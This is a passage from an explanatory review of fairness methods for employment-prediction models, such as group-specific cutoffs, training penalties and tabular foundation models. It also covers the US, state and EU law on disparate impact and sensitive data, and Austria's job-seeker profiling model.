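3. Take the better scores and choose group cutoffs that maximize accuracy while keeping the gap within 3 points.
4. Compare the result with the fairness-trained model's original 81%.

Cruz and Hardt did this for all 1,000 models on each task. Using records set aside for this purpose, they picked the model that was most accurate after unprocessing, then adjusted its cutoffs for every permitted gap in steps of one percentage point. On separate test records, that model with adjusted cutoffs matched or beat all the others at every size of gap, within the margin of error, in all 11 set-ups. Finding the cutoffs usually took a few seconds, while one popular training method took about ten times as long as training an ordinary model.

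On ACSEmployment, the most accurate model reached 83.1%. Cruz and Hardt say the dataset has 2.3 million records, which may be a slip for 3.2 million, since this accuracy fits data that include children. When they kept only White and Black people, the equalized-odds gap was below one point before any correction. The blind Alabama model described earlier also had almost identical error rates for these two groups. A fairness method has little to fix in this two-group version of the task, and Cruz and Hardt discourage using it to compare methods. They did not test sex or disability.

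Separate cutoffs work well when the scores are close to the best possible, which is plausible for boosted trees on census tables. Other researchers have constructed cases in which cutoffs do worse than fairness training, although no such case appeared among the study's 11,000 models. The study did not cover images or text. It also assumes that equal error rates are the goal, and Cruz and Hardt say they offer nothing new on whether to pursue it.

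### How the ranking changes with groups and output

The ABCFair benchmark compares ten methods: four that alter the data, five that alter training, and Cruz and Hardt's separate cutoffs. Defrance and colleagues argue that no method is best in general, because the ranking depends on what a user needs. Their published census results are for public health insurance, not employment.

The table shows some of their results for demographic parity when they check sex, age and race separately. The middle column gives the accuracy of yes-or-no decisions at the strictest limit, a violation of at most 0.10. The last column gives the AUC, which measures how well the model's scores rank people.

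| Method | Accuracy of decisions | AUC of scores |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 78.8%, but far over the limit | 81.2% |
| Separate cutoffs | 77.5% | About 68% |
| Exponentiated gradient (repeated training on reweighted records) | 49.6% | 65% to 71%, depending on the limit |
| Fairret KL (a penalty on the gap during training) | Did not reach the limit | 81.2% |

Separate cutoffs are clearly the best method for decisions but among the worst for scores, probably because turning scores into yes or no discards the ranking among people on the same side of the cutoff. An agency whose caseworkers look at each person's score would do better with the penalty, because it lost no AUC at any limit on the gap in average scores. However, the penalty could not meet the strictest limit on decisions.

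The results also depend on how people are grouped. With two groups, most methods met the limits with almost no loss of accuracy. With combinations of sex, age and race, only separate cutoffs and exponentiated gradient met the strictest limit on decisions, with accuracies of 78.3% and 72.3%. Methods that alter the data were the worst at reaching small gaps, so a comparison limited to two groups would have overstated how well they work.

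Defrance and colleagues also question ranking methods by accuracy. Their dataset of 856 students records both a person's guess about whether each student would succeed and the actual outcome. They trained the models on the guesses, which they assume are more biased. Fairer models were less accurate when judged against the guesses, as usual, but more accurate when judged against the actual outcomes. The methods that had looked best on the usual trade-off between fairness and accuracy did worse against the actual outcomes. Cruz and Hardt measured accuracy against recorded labels, which is reasonable for employment status but not for labels that record biased hiring decisions.

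### Using the attribute only in training

Separate cutoffs need to know everyone's group. As Defrance and colleagues point out, collecting such sensitive information for every prediction raises privacy concerns and is often infeasible. Many methods therefore use the attribute in training and then discard it. One common approach adds a penalty to the quantity that training minimizes:

total loss = prediction error + λ × gap between groups

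The number λ sets how much accuracy the developer will give up for a smaller gap. In each round, the training program uses the group labels to calculate the gap and adjusts the model's weights to reduce the total. Since the group isn't one of the model's inputs, training can raise a group's selection rate only by giving more weight to inputs that are common in that group. Another approach trains a second model, called an adversary, to predict the group from the first model's internal calculations, and penalizes the first model when the adversary predicts correctly.

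Lipton and colleagues use the term disparate learning processes for methods that use the attribute in training but not in the finished model. They object that these methods still treat groups differently, but in a concealed and less accurate way. In their simulated hiring data, men have more work experience on average and women tend to have longer hair. An ordinary model selects on experience and so selects more men. A model trained to equalize hiring rates without using sex as an input favors applicants with long hair, which has nothing to do with the job. As a result, some short-haired women lose offers they would otherwise have received, and some long-haired men gain offers.

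Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for 100 jobs, and 60 of the men and 40 of the women have the required experience. Eighty of the women and 20 of the men have long hair, and within each sex, hair length is unrelated to experience. A rule blind to sex can equalize the hiring rates of men and women by rejecting a quarter of the experienced applicants with short hair and hiring a quarter of the inexperienced applicants with long hair.

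| | Experience only | Separate rules for men and women | Blind rule that uses hair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women hired | 40 | 50 | 50 |
| Men hired | 60 | 50 | 50 |
| Experienced women turned away | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Experienced men turned away | 0 | 10 | 12 |
| Inexperienced women hired | 0 | 10 | 12 |
| Inexperienced men hired | 0 | 0 | 2 |

Both corrections hire 50 men and 50 women, but the blind rule changes 28 decisions and separate rules change only 20. Two experienced women lose jobs under the blind rule, even though it is meant to help women. The weaker the link between hair and sex, the more decisions the blind rule has to change.

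The same thing happened with data on graduate admissions. When Lipton and colleagues applied a training-only method, 43 applicants went from admitted to rejected, including five women. *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective* (2020), which Lipton co-wrote, explains that the method favored applicants in subfields that more women had chosen, such as human-computer interaction, over those in subfields with more men, such as machine learning. The paper argues that such a rule could worsen the injustice it is meant to correct. A woman who wants to study machine learning would have a poorer chance of admission than before, which might discourage women from entering the subfields where they are scarcest.

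On ACSEmployment, the nearest equivalent of hair length would be marital status or place in the household, which vary by sex and race. But these inputs also help to predict employment, so giving them extra weight is less arbitrary than rewarding long hair.

Lipton and colleagues' objection is strongest when the developer could use separate cutoffs. An employer that doesn't know applicants' sex, or isn't allowed to act on it, has to choose between a blind correction and none. Xian and Zhao (2024) work out the most accurate correction for that situation in *A Unified Post-Processing Framework for Group Fairness in Classification*. Their method estimates from the inputs how likely a person is to belong to each group, and adjusts the person's cutoff in proportion.

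For example, suppose the cutoffs would be 0.7 for men and 0.3 for women if sex were known. If a person's inputs suggest an 80% chance of being a woman, the cutoff is 0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.3, or 0.38. A man would also get this lower cutoff if his inputs, such as long hair, suggested the same 80% chance. A short-haired woman whose inputs suggest a 20% chance would face a cutoff of 0.62. The adjustments would have to be larger than with known sex, because some of the benefit goes to people it isn't meant for.

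Xian and Zhao prove that a rule of this form is the most accurate one that keeps the gap within a given limit, if the estimates of the outcome and the group are both perfect. Errors in the group estimates can leave part of the gap. Their result supports part of the objection, since even the best blind correction sorts people by how much they resemble a group. However, an auditor can see how much the rule moved each person's cutoff and why, whereas a penalty during training hides the same adjustment in the model's weights.

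### Tabular foundation models

Tabular foundation models are a newer kind of large pretrained network that can classify rows of a table without further training. They use examples supplied with the request, called the context. TabPFN, one of the best known, was trained on millions of artificial tables. With these models, a developer who wants fairer predictions can also change the examples instead of the model.

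*Towards Fair In-Context Learning with Tabular Foundation Models* (Kenfack, Ebrahimi Kahou and Aïvodji, 2025) tested this with TabPFN on ACSEmployment records from Alabama, with sex as the protected attribute. The table shows averages over repeated runs. The last column shows how accurately TabPFN predicted a person's sex from the data after each intervention.

| Context examples | Accuracy | Demographic-parity gap, in points | Equalized-odds gap, in points | Sex guessed correctly |
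|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen at random | 82.2% | 1.1 | 8.2 | 64% |
| Equal numbers of men and women | 82.1% | 1.1 | 8.2 | 64% |
| Inputs altered to remove correlation with sex | 82.4% | 3.9 | 5.5 | 100% |
| Only people whose sex is hard to guess | 81.7% | 0.8 | 7.0 | 58% |

Balancing the sexes made no difference. Removing the correlation with sex backfired, because it made sex perfectly recoverable. The method subtracts from each input the part that sex predicts, which differs for men and women. A schooling code of 19, for instance, might become 18.93 for every woman and 19.07 for every man. The original codes are whole numbers, so the decimals reveal the person's sex. When Kenfack and colleagues altered only the context examples and not the test records, TabPFN's accuracy at predicting sex fell to 53%.

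This leak more than tripled the selection gap, but it also reduced the equalized-odds gap and slightly raised accuracy. An auditor who cares about errors might therefore prefer this version, even though it has hidden access to everyone's sex. In Cruz and Hardt's study, which measured gaps by race, the most accurate model on ACSEmployment also used this alteration, possibly because of a similar leak.

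The last method in the table uses a separate model to predict each person's sex and keeps only examples for which that model can't rule out either sex with 95% confidence. It reduced both gaps and lowered accuracy by half a point. The drop in the selection gap, from 1.1 points to 0.8, is smaller than the variation between runs, and the drop in the equalized-odds gap is only somewhat larger than the variation. It is unclear from the paper whether sex was an input to TabPFN in the baseline, so these results can't show the effect of hiding the column alone.

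*Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models* builds the correction into pretraining. Its model, FairTFM, was pretrained on 300,000 artificial tables. In each table, the program picked one column as the protected attribute, and an adversary was trained to predict it from the model's internal calculations. A user marks the protected attribute in the context examples, but the model does not receive it for the people whose outcomes it predicts. The next table gives averages over 120 census tasks, including 24 versions of ACSEmployment, with gaps measured by sex, race or age.

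| Model | Accuracy | Demographic-parity gap, in points | Equalized-odds gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFN 2.5 | 77.0% | 12.1 | 14.5 |
| Boosted trees | 74.4% | 11.6 | 14.4 |
| FairTFM, weak correction | 72.9% | 7.7 | 9.8 |
| FairTFM, strong correction | 68.8% | 5.9 | 7.2 |

TabPFN 2.5 does not receive the protected attribute at prediction either, and its gaps are about as large as those of the boosted trees, so hiding the attribute was not enough to narrow them. Suppressing its proxies as well cut the gaps by about a third with the weak correction and by half with the strong one. Part of FairTFM's loss in accuracy comes from its much simpler design. On ten tasks, an uncorrected model of the same design was about as accurate as the weakly corrected one and had larger gaps.

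These averages are weak evidence about employment by race or sex, because a third of the tasks compare people on either side of age 25, and age is a strong predictor of employment. Lipton and colleagues' objection also applies differently here, because a model that suppresses the traces of sex can't favor people for having long hair. It does lose useful information associated with sex, such as marital status.

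Kenfack and colleagues left corrections to the finished predictions for later work, and the main comparisons in *Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models* don't include separate cutoffs for each group. TabPFN's scores are at least as accurate as those of boosted trees, so separate cutoffs might narrow its gaps with less loss of accuracy than either the altered examples or the new pretraining.

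## The dispute over blind and aware models in law and ethics

Using a separate cutoff for each group can narrow a gap with little loss of accuracy, but it makes a person's result depend on race or sex. Benchmarks can't settle whether that is acceptable. Some people hold that decisions must never depend on a protected attribute, while others argue that a blind model, which doesn't use the attribute, hides harm and can make it worse. A middle position is that auditors and designers may use the attribute, but decisions about individuals may not depend on it. These positions are easier to compare if we distinguish between using the attribute as a model input, as a label for audits and as a basis for corrections.

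| Position | As an input | As an audit label | As a correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blindness | Never | Supporters disagree | Never |
| Awareness | Yes, if it improves predictions for disadvantaged people | Yes | Yes, including separate cutoffs |
| Audit and design only | Not in the finished model | Yes | Only by changing the model before anyone uses it |

### The case for blindness

The moral argument for blindness is that an applicant should not lose a job because of how other people of the same race or sex have fared. Blindness also guarantees that changing only a protected attribute leaves the prediction the same, which is easy to test. Anyone who instead wants equal results across groups has to choose between conflicting measures.

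This argument supports removing the attribute from the inputs and rejecting separate cutoffs, but not deleting the labels used for auditing, which don't affect predictions. Some opponents of race-conscious policy nevertheless want less demographic data collected. In July 2026 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces employment discrimination law, voted 2–1 to propose ending the annual reports in which larger employers count their workers by sex, race and ethnicity. Its chair, Andrea Lucas, argued that the reports may encourage employers to discriminate in order to diversify their staff (Olson and Savage, 2026, *US civil rights agency moves to end demographic data collection*).

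That is a prediction about how employers behave, and acting on it would make a manager's deliberate bias harder to detect. The reports count staff, not applicants, so they were never enough to audit a hiring model. But the same reasoning would apply to applicant data.

### The case for awareness

In *Big Data's Disparate Impact* (2016), Solon Barocas and Andrew Selbst explain how choices made before anyone decides whether to include race can lead a model to disadvantage a group. Developers choose what to predict, and a "good employee" might mean one with high sales, few absences or long service. They take their labels from past decisions, which may have been biased, and from records that may cover some groups badly. Deleting the race column does not correct these problems. A prejudiced employer could also pick inputs that stand in for race and then point to the missing column as proof of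 innocence, which Barocas and Selbst call masking.

Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues argue in *Algorithmic Fairness* (2018) that blindness can also hurt the people it is supposed to protect. Suppose 80 students in group A and 20 in group B have the same admission test score. Many in group A were coached for the test, so only 60% of group A will do well at college, compared with 75% of group B. A blind model gives all 100 students a 63% chance of doing well. With a cutoff of 70%, it rejects everyone, while an aware model admits the 20 from group B. Using data on US students, they found that a model that included race would let a college admit more Black students without lowering the expected grades of its admitted students. They conclude that a college that cares about equity should use race to predict as accurately as it can, and then pursue equity by choosing its cutoffs.

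However, an aware model can leave a disadvantaged group worse off than a blind one when separate cutoffs for each group are unavailable. An employer that screened applicants with an employment model that receives the disability flag would reject qualified disabled people because most disabled people have no job. Kleinberg and colleagues would respond by lowering the cutoff for the group. US law largely bars employers from setting different cutoffs by race or sex, and a 2023 Supreme Court ruling barred colleges from doing so by race.

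### The case for auditing and design only

A developer can leave an attribute such as race or disability out of the finished model, so that the model cannot use it directly, and still keep it in the audit data. The developer can then find a gap, trace it to a bad label or an inaccessible test, and fix the cause. People on both sides of the dispute can accept much of this approach.

But design choices affect decisions about people. In Lipton and colleagues' hair-length example, some women lost offers because the developers used sex in training, even though the model never received anyone's sex. Using an attribute in design is easiest to defend when designers use it to find and remove a fault, and hardest to defend when they use it to reach a target through inputs unrelated to the job.

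### How a disparate impact claim proceeds

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bans employment discrimination by race, color, religion, sex or national origin. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the Supreme Court interpreted the law to cover disparate impact. The company required a high-school education or a passing score on a general intelligence test. Neither was significantly related to job performance, and both worked against Black applicants and employees. The lower courts had found no intent to discriminate, but the Supreme Court held that the requirements were unlawful anyway. Congress added disparate impact to the statute in 1991.

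A claim that reaches trial now has three steps. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises federal agencies on the law, set them out in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (June 2026) and argued for a narrower reading of each. The table compares the current steps with the narrower readings, using that document for both.

| Step | Under the statute | On the Office of Legal Counsel's reading |
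|---|---|---|
| The worker shows harm | A particular practice causes a disparate impact | The worker must also rule out outside factors and the employer's other practices, starting with the first complaint |
| The employer justifies the practice | It is job-related and consistent with business necessity | It only has to be a rational or helpful way to serve a valid business purpose, and courts should presume that it is job-related |
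| The worker offers an alternative | The employer refuses another practice with less impact | The alternative must work equally well, including on cost, and the employer wins if this is debatable |

Suppose an employer's screening model selects 50% of White applicants and 30% of Black applicants. A rejected Black applicant could use those figures to show harm, but could not use a gap on ACSEmployment instead, because that gap doesn't reflect any particular employer's practice. In *Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio* (1989), the Supreme Court rejected even a comparison within one company, between a salmon company's mostly non-White cannery workers and its mostly White staff in other jobs, because the comparison did not identify a practice that had caused the difference.

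The employer would then have to connect the model's scores to the job. A model trained to predict whether people are employed would be hard to defend, since having a job somewhere is poor evidence of being able to do the job in question. If the employer succeeded, the applicant could still win by finding another model that served the employer's needs and had a smaller gap. Ordinary models can differ in this way, as logistic regression and the neural network did in the California audit.

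Barocas and Selbst doubt that the doctrine will catch many models, because employers can usually defend a model that really predicts a job-related outcome, even if it reproduces past discrimination. On the Office of Legal Counsel's reading, the employer would hardly ever lose. Its list of presumptively job-related requirements includes aptitude tests and high-school graduation, which closely resemble those the Court struck down in *Griggs*. The office's treatment of alternatives is also open to question, because it relies partly on *Wards Cove*, while the 1991 statute requires courts to apply the law on alternatives as it stood on June 4, 1989, the day before that decision.

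### Where the four-fifths rule comes from

The four-fifths rule comes from advisers to a California state commission, who devised it in the early 1970s, not from Title VII. In 1978 four federal agencies adopted it in the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which tell employers how to check and justify tests. The rule gave enforcement staff a quick way to decide which cases deserved attention. Under the guidelines, a smaller difference can still count as adverse impact if it is statistically and practically significant, and a larger one may not count if it is based on few people.

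*Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009) shows how little the four-fifths rule settles. New Haven, Connecticut, gave its firefighters an exam for promotion to captain. Sixteen of 25 White candidates passed, as did three of eight Black and three of eight Hispanic candidates. The pass rate for both Black and Hispanic candidates was therefore 37.5%, compared with 64% for White candidates. The impact ratio was 0.59, far below the rule's threshold of 0.8. If two more Black candidates had passed, the ratio of the Black pass rate to the White pass rate would have been 0.98.

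The city threw out the results of this exam and of one for lieutenants because it feared a disparate impact claim. Eighteen firefighters, 17 of them White, sued for disparate treatment, and the Supreme Court ruled for them. The Court reasoned that a low ratio completes only the first step of a worker's disparate impact case, and that the city would have lost such a case only if the exams were not job-related or if it had refused an equally valid alternative with less impact. An employer may discard results because of race only if it has a "strong basis in evidence" that it would otherwise be liable for disparate impact. A ratio of 0.59 in an audit of a hiring model is therefore a good reason to examine the model, but it doesn't entitle the employer to change the results.

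### Why separate cutoffs are risky

Before 1991, public employment offices converted scores on a federal aptitude test into percentiles within each racial group, so a Black and a White applicant with the same answers could have different scores on the referral list. The Civil Rights Act of 1991 bans employers from adjusting the scores of "employment related tests", using different cutoffs for them or otherwise altering their results on the basis of race, color, religion, sex or national origin.

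The ban covers lowering one racial group's cutoff from 0.5 to 0.3, as in the previous section's invented example, if the score comes from such a test. It is less clear whether scoring a résumé counts as giving such a test. Even if it doesn't, the employer would still have to answer a claim of disparate treatment.

The Office of Legal Counsel makes the most serious legal argument for blindness, which draws a wider lesson from *Ricci*. Almost every hiring practice affects some group more than another. If unequal results create a risk of liability, employers will track results by race and change their decisions to reduce it. The government would then be pressuring private employers to discriminate, which the Constitution forbids the government to do itself. The office would therefore treat disparate impact only as a way of uncovering practices that probably reflect intentional discrimination.

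Former leaders of the enforcement agencies answered that the Supreme Court has for years enforced both parts of Title VII without finding a constitutional conflict. According to Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40 Year Old Guidance*, they also object that the office relies heavily on Justice Antonin Scalia's concurring opinion in *Ricci*, which no other justice joined. The majority left the constitutional question open. It dealt with the pressure on employers by requiring them to have strong evidence before taking race-based action, which is a much smaller change than the office proposes.

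### Pauline Kim's case for race-aware design

The majority in *Ricci* also accepted that an employer may consider, before giving a test, how to design it so that people of every race have a fair opportunity. The law professor Pauline Kim builds on this kind of distinction in *Race-Aware Algorithms*. She thinks many defenders of race-aware models concede too much by trying to justify them as affirmative action, which brings a heavy burden of proof. Employers already record race and try to recruit a more diverse pool of applicants, and courts have not treated such efforts as discrimination. Repairing a dataset that leaves out many Black workers, or replacing a biased prediction target, likewise removes an obstacle without preferring one applicant to another.

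Kim also argues that there is no single correct model against which to compare a fairer one. Several models can solve a problem equally well but give different predictions for the same person, so someone the final version rejects had no settled right to an earlier draft's result. In Zhang and Chu's retraining test, changing only the random seed changed some people's predictions, which supports the premise. The argument is weaker when an employer already has a working model and raises one group's cutoff, because it is then clear who lost a place and why. Kim accepts that some corrections are probably unlawful and places several uses of race at prediction time in a gray area.

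The Office of Legal Counsel takes the opposite view of motive and considers even a race-neutral change intentional discrimination if the employer makes it to alter the racial balance. On this view, an employer that chose the model with the smaller racial gap from two equally accurate ones might be breaking the law. This is hard to reconcile with the final step of a disparate impact claim, which the office keeps. Under that step, an employer can be liable for refusing such an alternative.

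### What counts as a racial proxy

People who want a blind model often want it free of proxies too, but they must first define what counts as a proxy. *The Algorithmic Racial Proxy*, an article in the *California Law Review*, distinguishes two legal concerns. Using a variable that is functionally equivalent to race amounts to disparate treatment. If the variable is only highly correlated with race, the concern is disparate impact. In ACSEmployment, the three difficulty columns are nearly equivalent to disability, while citizenship and schooling are only correlated with race.

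Courts have been inconsistent about which variables count as proxies for race. They have called location and ancestry proxies, but have declined to apply the term to pending criminal charges or to hairstyles strongly associated with a racial group. The article concludes that no formal property makes a variable a proxy. Deciding requires a moral and political judgment, which software developers now make with little legal supervision.

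The article also criticizes two technical methods meant to avoid this judgment. One removes the part of each input that race predicts, much as Kenfack and colleagues did with sex. This assumes that race exists separately from the removed traits, although officials have long used those traits to assign people to races. In the 1920s, for example, an appeals court had to decide whether Bhagat Singh Thind, an immigrant from India, was White and so could become a citizen. Its question to the Supreme Court mentioned his caste, "blood" and birthplace. The other method examines only the results, but the developer must still decide how large a racial difference is acceptable.

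The article is right that statistics can't settle the dispute, but they can narrow it. People who dispute whether schooling is a proxy can still agree on how well it predicts race, how much accuracy it adds and how the gap changes without it. Illinois has decided the question by statute for zip codes, which its law on AI in employment bars as proxies for protected characteristics, according to WashU Law.

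### Federal policy since April 2025

In April 2025 President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14281, *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy*. It sets a policy of eliminating disparate impact liability "to the maximum degree possible" and orders agencies to give low priority to enforcing it. The order overstates the doctrine by describing it as a nearly insurmountable presumption of discrimination wherever results differ between groups. An employer can justify a practice, and New Haven's exams showed large differences without creating a strong case for liability. *Trump's Executive Order*, by the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights, also argues that the order misunderstands the law.

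The EEOC planned to close nearly all pending charges based solely on disparate impact by the end of September 2025, according to an internal memo described in Bloomberg Law's *EEOC to Close Workers' Disparate Impact Job Bias Charges* (2025). One worker whose charge was closed under this plan had complained that Amazon's delivery quotas left drivers little chance to use a bathroom, which she said harmed women more. She is suing the agency, arguing among other things that it violated its statutory duties, the National Law Review reports.

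The Office of Legal Counsel's opinion followed on June 9, 2026, and other agencies soon acted on it. Effective July 31, the Office of Personnel Management removed references to the Uniform Guidelines from its hiring regulations, according to NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References From Federal Hiring Regulations*. In October the EEOC withdrew its 2012 guidance on arrest and conviction records. It has also sent a proposal to rescind the Uniform Guidelines to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. The government's regulatory agenda projected final action in November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027, according to the National Law Review, but no final rule appears to have followed by early December.

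Rescission would remove the EEOC's own statement of the four-fifths rule, but it would not repeal the statute, and auditors could still calculate impact ratios. The agency also says in its summary that rescission would not affect other agencies' use of the guidelines.

The EEOC also proposes to stop collecting group data through employer reports, which have existed since 1966 and cover companies with at least 100 workers and federal contractors with at least 50. Greene (2026), in *Trump Administration Moves to Stop Collecting Demographic Data on U.S. Workers*, quotes the agency's claim that it does not need the data to enforce the law. The agency also cites the burden on employers in its proposal, which it opened for comment until August 24 (EEOC, 2026). Yet the Office of Legal Counsel accepts statistics as one form of evidence of intentional discrimination, and such statistics require records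 of who belongs to which group.

### What private plaintiffs and states can still do

An executive order or a legal opinion cannot amend Title VII or overrule the Supreme Court, so workers can still bring disparate impact claims unless the courts decide otherwise. Arnall Golden Gregory's *DOJ Concludes Title VII Disparate Impact Liability Is Unconstitutional* and the National Women's Law Center's *OLC EEOC Opinion Explainer* (2026) both make this point. But if the EEOC closes a worker's charge, the worker has 90 days to sue after receiving a letter of permission, and must do so without the agency's investigators. Losing their help is a serious obstacle in a case about a model, because the employer or its supplier holds the scores.

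Charlotte Burrows, who chaired the EEOC before the change in policy, considers disparate impact one of the few existing ways to hold employers responsible for automated hiring (*A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, 2026). Proving that someone intended a model to discriminate is difficult, since even its developers may be unable to explain a rejection. A disparate impact claim is based on the model's effects, so it does not require proof of intent.

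Several states have strengthened their own laws. New York and New Jersey adopted disparate impact rules in late 2025, and Illinois followed with a law that takes effect in January 2027, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *The State of Employment Law*. California, Colorado and Minnesota already had such laws. New Jersey's rule incorporates the Uniform Guidelines, so the four-fifths rule could still apply there after the EEOC drops it. New Jersey also lets a worker win by showing that a less discriminatory alternative exists, even if it is not equally effective, according to DCI Consulting's *More States Uphold Disparate Impact Theory Despite Federal Opposition*. The Office of Legal Counsel would not allow that under federal law.

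Other states have written rules specifically for AI:

- In Texas, a disparate impact is not enough by itself to show that an employer used AI with intent to discriminate, according to Troutman Pepper Locke.
- In Connecticut, employers facing a complaint may present evidence that they tested their system for bias, according to MultiState's *AI Hiring Laws by State See Major Progress This Year*.
- Colorado requires employers to tell applicants about automated systems and explain adverse results. Enforcement has been on hold during a lawsuit by the AI company xAI, as Epstein Becker Green's *Workplace AI Regulation in 2026* describes.

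The state laws may be vulnerable to federal challenge. Executive Order 14281 directs the attorney general to examine whether federal law overrides state rules on disparate impact or whether those rules violate the Constitution. If courts accepted the Office of Legal Counsel's constitutional argument, the state laws would also be under threat, because the guarantee of equal protection binds the states too. For now, an employer may face one standard from the federal government and another from a private plaintiff or a state. Bloomberg Law's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026) reports that the office's opinion has complicated employers' decisions about whether to keep testing for disparate impact.

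### What New York City's audits cover

New York City's Local Law 144 requires an annual independent audit of automated tools that employers use for hiring or promotion. The audit must report selection or scoring rates and impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by the combination of the two, such as Hispanic women. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool.

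The city's audit law does not require audits to cover disability or age. A tool that rejects everyone who uses a screen reader could therefore satisfy the audit requirement, although it might violate federal disability law. The audit law's categories come from the federal employer reports that the EEOC wants to abolish. If they are abolished, the city will probably have to define the categories itself.

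### Why disability law is different

Disability discrimination in employment falls under the Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA) of 1990, not Title VII. The ADA requires employers to make reasonable accommodations for qualified applicants and workers unless this would cause undue hardship. Employers must generally apply the same rule to people of every race and sex, but applying the same rule to a disabled person can violate the ADA. For example, an employer that gives all applicants a timed online test may have to give a blind applicant more time or a different format.

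The ADA also bans selection criteria that tend to screen out people with disabilities unless the criteria are job-related and consistent with business necessity. A single person can bring such a claim without comparing selection rates. In Trewin's example of a test that works badly with screen readers, the five rejected applicants could complain by showing how the test penalized them, even without a low impact ratio.

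Separate treatment also carries less legal risk for disability than for race. The 1991 ban on adjusting scores does not list disability, and since 2008 the ADA has barred claims by people who say an employer discriminated against them for not being disabled. Unlike a lower cutoff by race, a lower cutoff for all disabled applicants might therefore be lawful under the ADA, but it would be a poor substitute for accommodation.

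Employers have trouble getting the disability labels they need for an audit. The ADA generally forbids them to ask about disabilities before making a job offer. Federal contractors were an exception because they had to invite applicants to state on a standard form whether they had a disability. According to DLA Piper's *US federal*, contractors had to stop using the form by September 21, 2026. Testing the tool directly with screen readers and other aids doesn't require these labels.

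### The European rule on sensitive data

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation bans the processing of "special categories" of personal data, including racial or ethnic origin and health, unless an exception applies. Information on disability usually counts as health data. Sex is not a special category, so a European company can audit a model by sex much more easily than by race or disability.

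The EU's AI Act of 2024 added an exception for auditing. Article 10(5) lets providers of high-risk systems, which include most hiring tools, process special categories of data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The provider must show that other data, such as synthetic or anonymous records, would not be enough. It must also limit access to the data, keep them from other parties, record why it needed them, and delete them once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends.

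In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changing the exception in a package called the Digital Omnibus. The draft would extend it to other AI systems and to organizations that use a system they didn't build. It would also replace "strictly necessary" with "necessary", a change that European data protection authorities opposed in early 2026. The package would postpone the duties for high-risk systems as well, so which standard applies to a company, and from when, depends on the amended text.

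The 2024 exception is close to the position that attributes belong in auditing and design. It lets a provider use race to find a biased label or retrain a model. A provider would struggle to use it to run separate cutoffs by race, because those require each person's race when the decision is made, and the provider must delete the data once it has corrected the bias.

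## What employment systems in use show

A gap on ACSEmployment is a gap in predictions that nobody uses to make decisions. The closest systems that do affect people are run by public employment services, the state agencies that register job seekers and pay for training and other support. Several of these agencies have built models that estimate a job seeker's chance of finding work from inputs much like the benchmark's, such as age, sex, schooling and health.

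These models cover only people who have registered as job seekers, so differences between groups in the number of children or retired people cannot affect the models' gaps. The models also predict a future event, whereas the ESR label records whether someone worked in a particular week.

### The Austrian model

Austria's employment agency had a private company build its model and tested it briefly in autumn 2018, but never used it in regular service, according to *On the Impact of Explanations on Understanding of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2023). The model would have scored people when they registered, and an adviser would have confirmed or corrected the result. *Fairness in Algorithmic Profiling* (Achterhold, Mühlböck and colleagues, 2025) describes three tiers.

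| Tier | Predicted chance of work | Support from the agency |
|---|---|---|
| High | Over 66% for at least 90 days of work in the next seven months | Less, because these people should find work anyway |
| Medium | Everyone else | The usual measures, such as training |
| Low | Under 25% for at least 180 days of work in the next two years | None of its own measures; an outside provider takes over |

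The agency wanted to spend its money on the people who would gain most from it, and to help advisers assess each case faster and more consistently.

*Information That Matters* (2024) lists the inputs as sex, age group, citizenship, schooling, health impairment, care duties (counted only for women), occupation, the regional labor market, and the person's record of jobs, unemployment and earlier support.

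At first the agency released neither the data nor a detailed description. On request, it shared a paper with a logistic regression, which it later called a simplified version of the procedure it used. In the main model, being a woman or a citizen of a country outside the EU lowered the predicted chance of finding work soon. Separate versions covered people with short or incomplete records, such as young adults. The table below shows some of the coefficients that Achterhold and colleagues list for the young-adult version. The last column shows how each one changes the odds, meaning the chance of finding work divided by the chance of not finding it.

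| Input | Coefficient | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| Female | +0.20 | 1.22 |
| Care duties (women only) | −1.05 | 0.35 |
| Health impairment | −0.82 | 0.44 |
| Vocational school instead of grade school | +1.10 | 3.00 |
| Region of type 5 instead of type 1 | −0.71 | 0.49 |

In the last column, the coefficients are read as natural logarithms, the usual form in logistic regression. They are base-10 logarithms according to a note in the study, but vocational school would then multiply the odds by more than 12, which is implausible.

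The next table applies the model to 22-year-olds who went to vocational school and live in a type 1 region, with all other inputs at their base values. The coefficients sum to t, and the predicted chance is 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ).

| Person | Total | Predicted chance | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Man, with or without children | 1.09 | 75% | High |
| Woman without care duties | 1.29 | 78% | High |
| Woman with care duties | 0.24 | 56% | Medium |
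| Man with a health impairment | 0.27 | 57% | Medium |
| Woman with care duties and a health impairment | −0.58 | 36% | Medium |

The model records care duties only for women, so a father who looks after his children gets the same score as a man without any. Deleting the sex column would not remove sex from the model, because a yes for care duties would still identify a woman. In this example, the mother's lower score also gets her more support than the father. Older job seekers with a low enough score would have fallen into the low tier and lost the agency's own measures, but young adults could not be placed in that tier.

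#### The critics and the agency

Critics were mainly concerned about the low tier. *When Small Decisions Have Big Impact* (Kern, Bach and colleagues, 2024) cites an analysis by Doris Allhutter and others, who argued that groups with a history of discrimination were more likely to be placed in that tier and would then get less support, increasing existing inequality. The agency denied that the system discriminated. According to *Fairness in Algorithmic Profiling* (Kern, Bach and colleagues, 2021), the documentation gave an accuracy of 80% for both women and men. Equal accuracy doesn't rule out the problem the critics described, because a model can be wrong equally often about two groups but in opposite directions.

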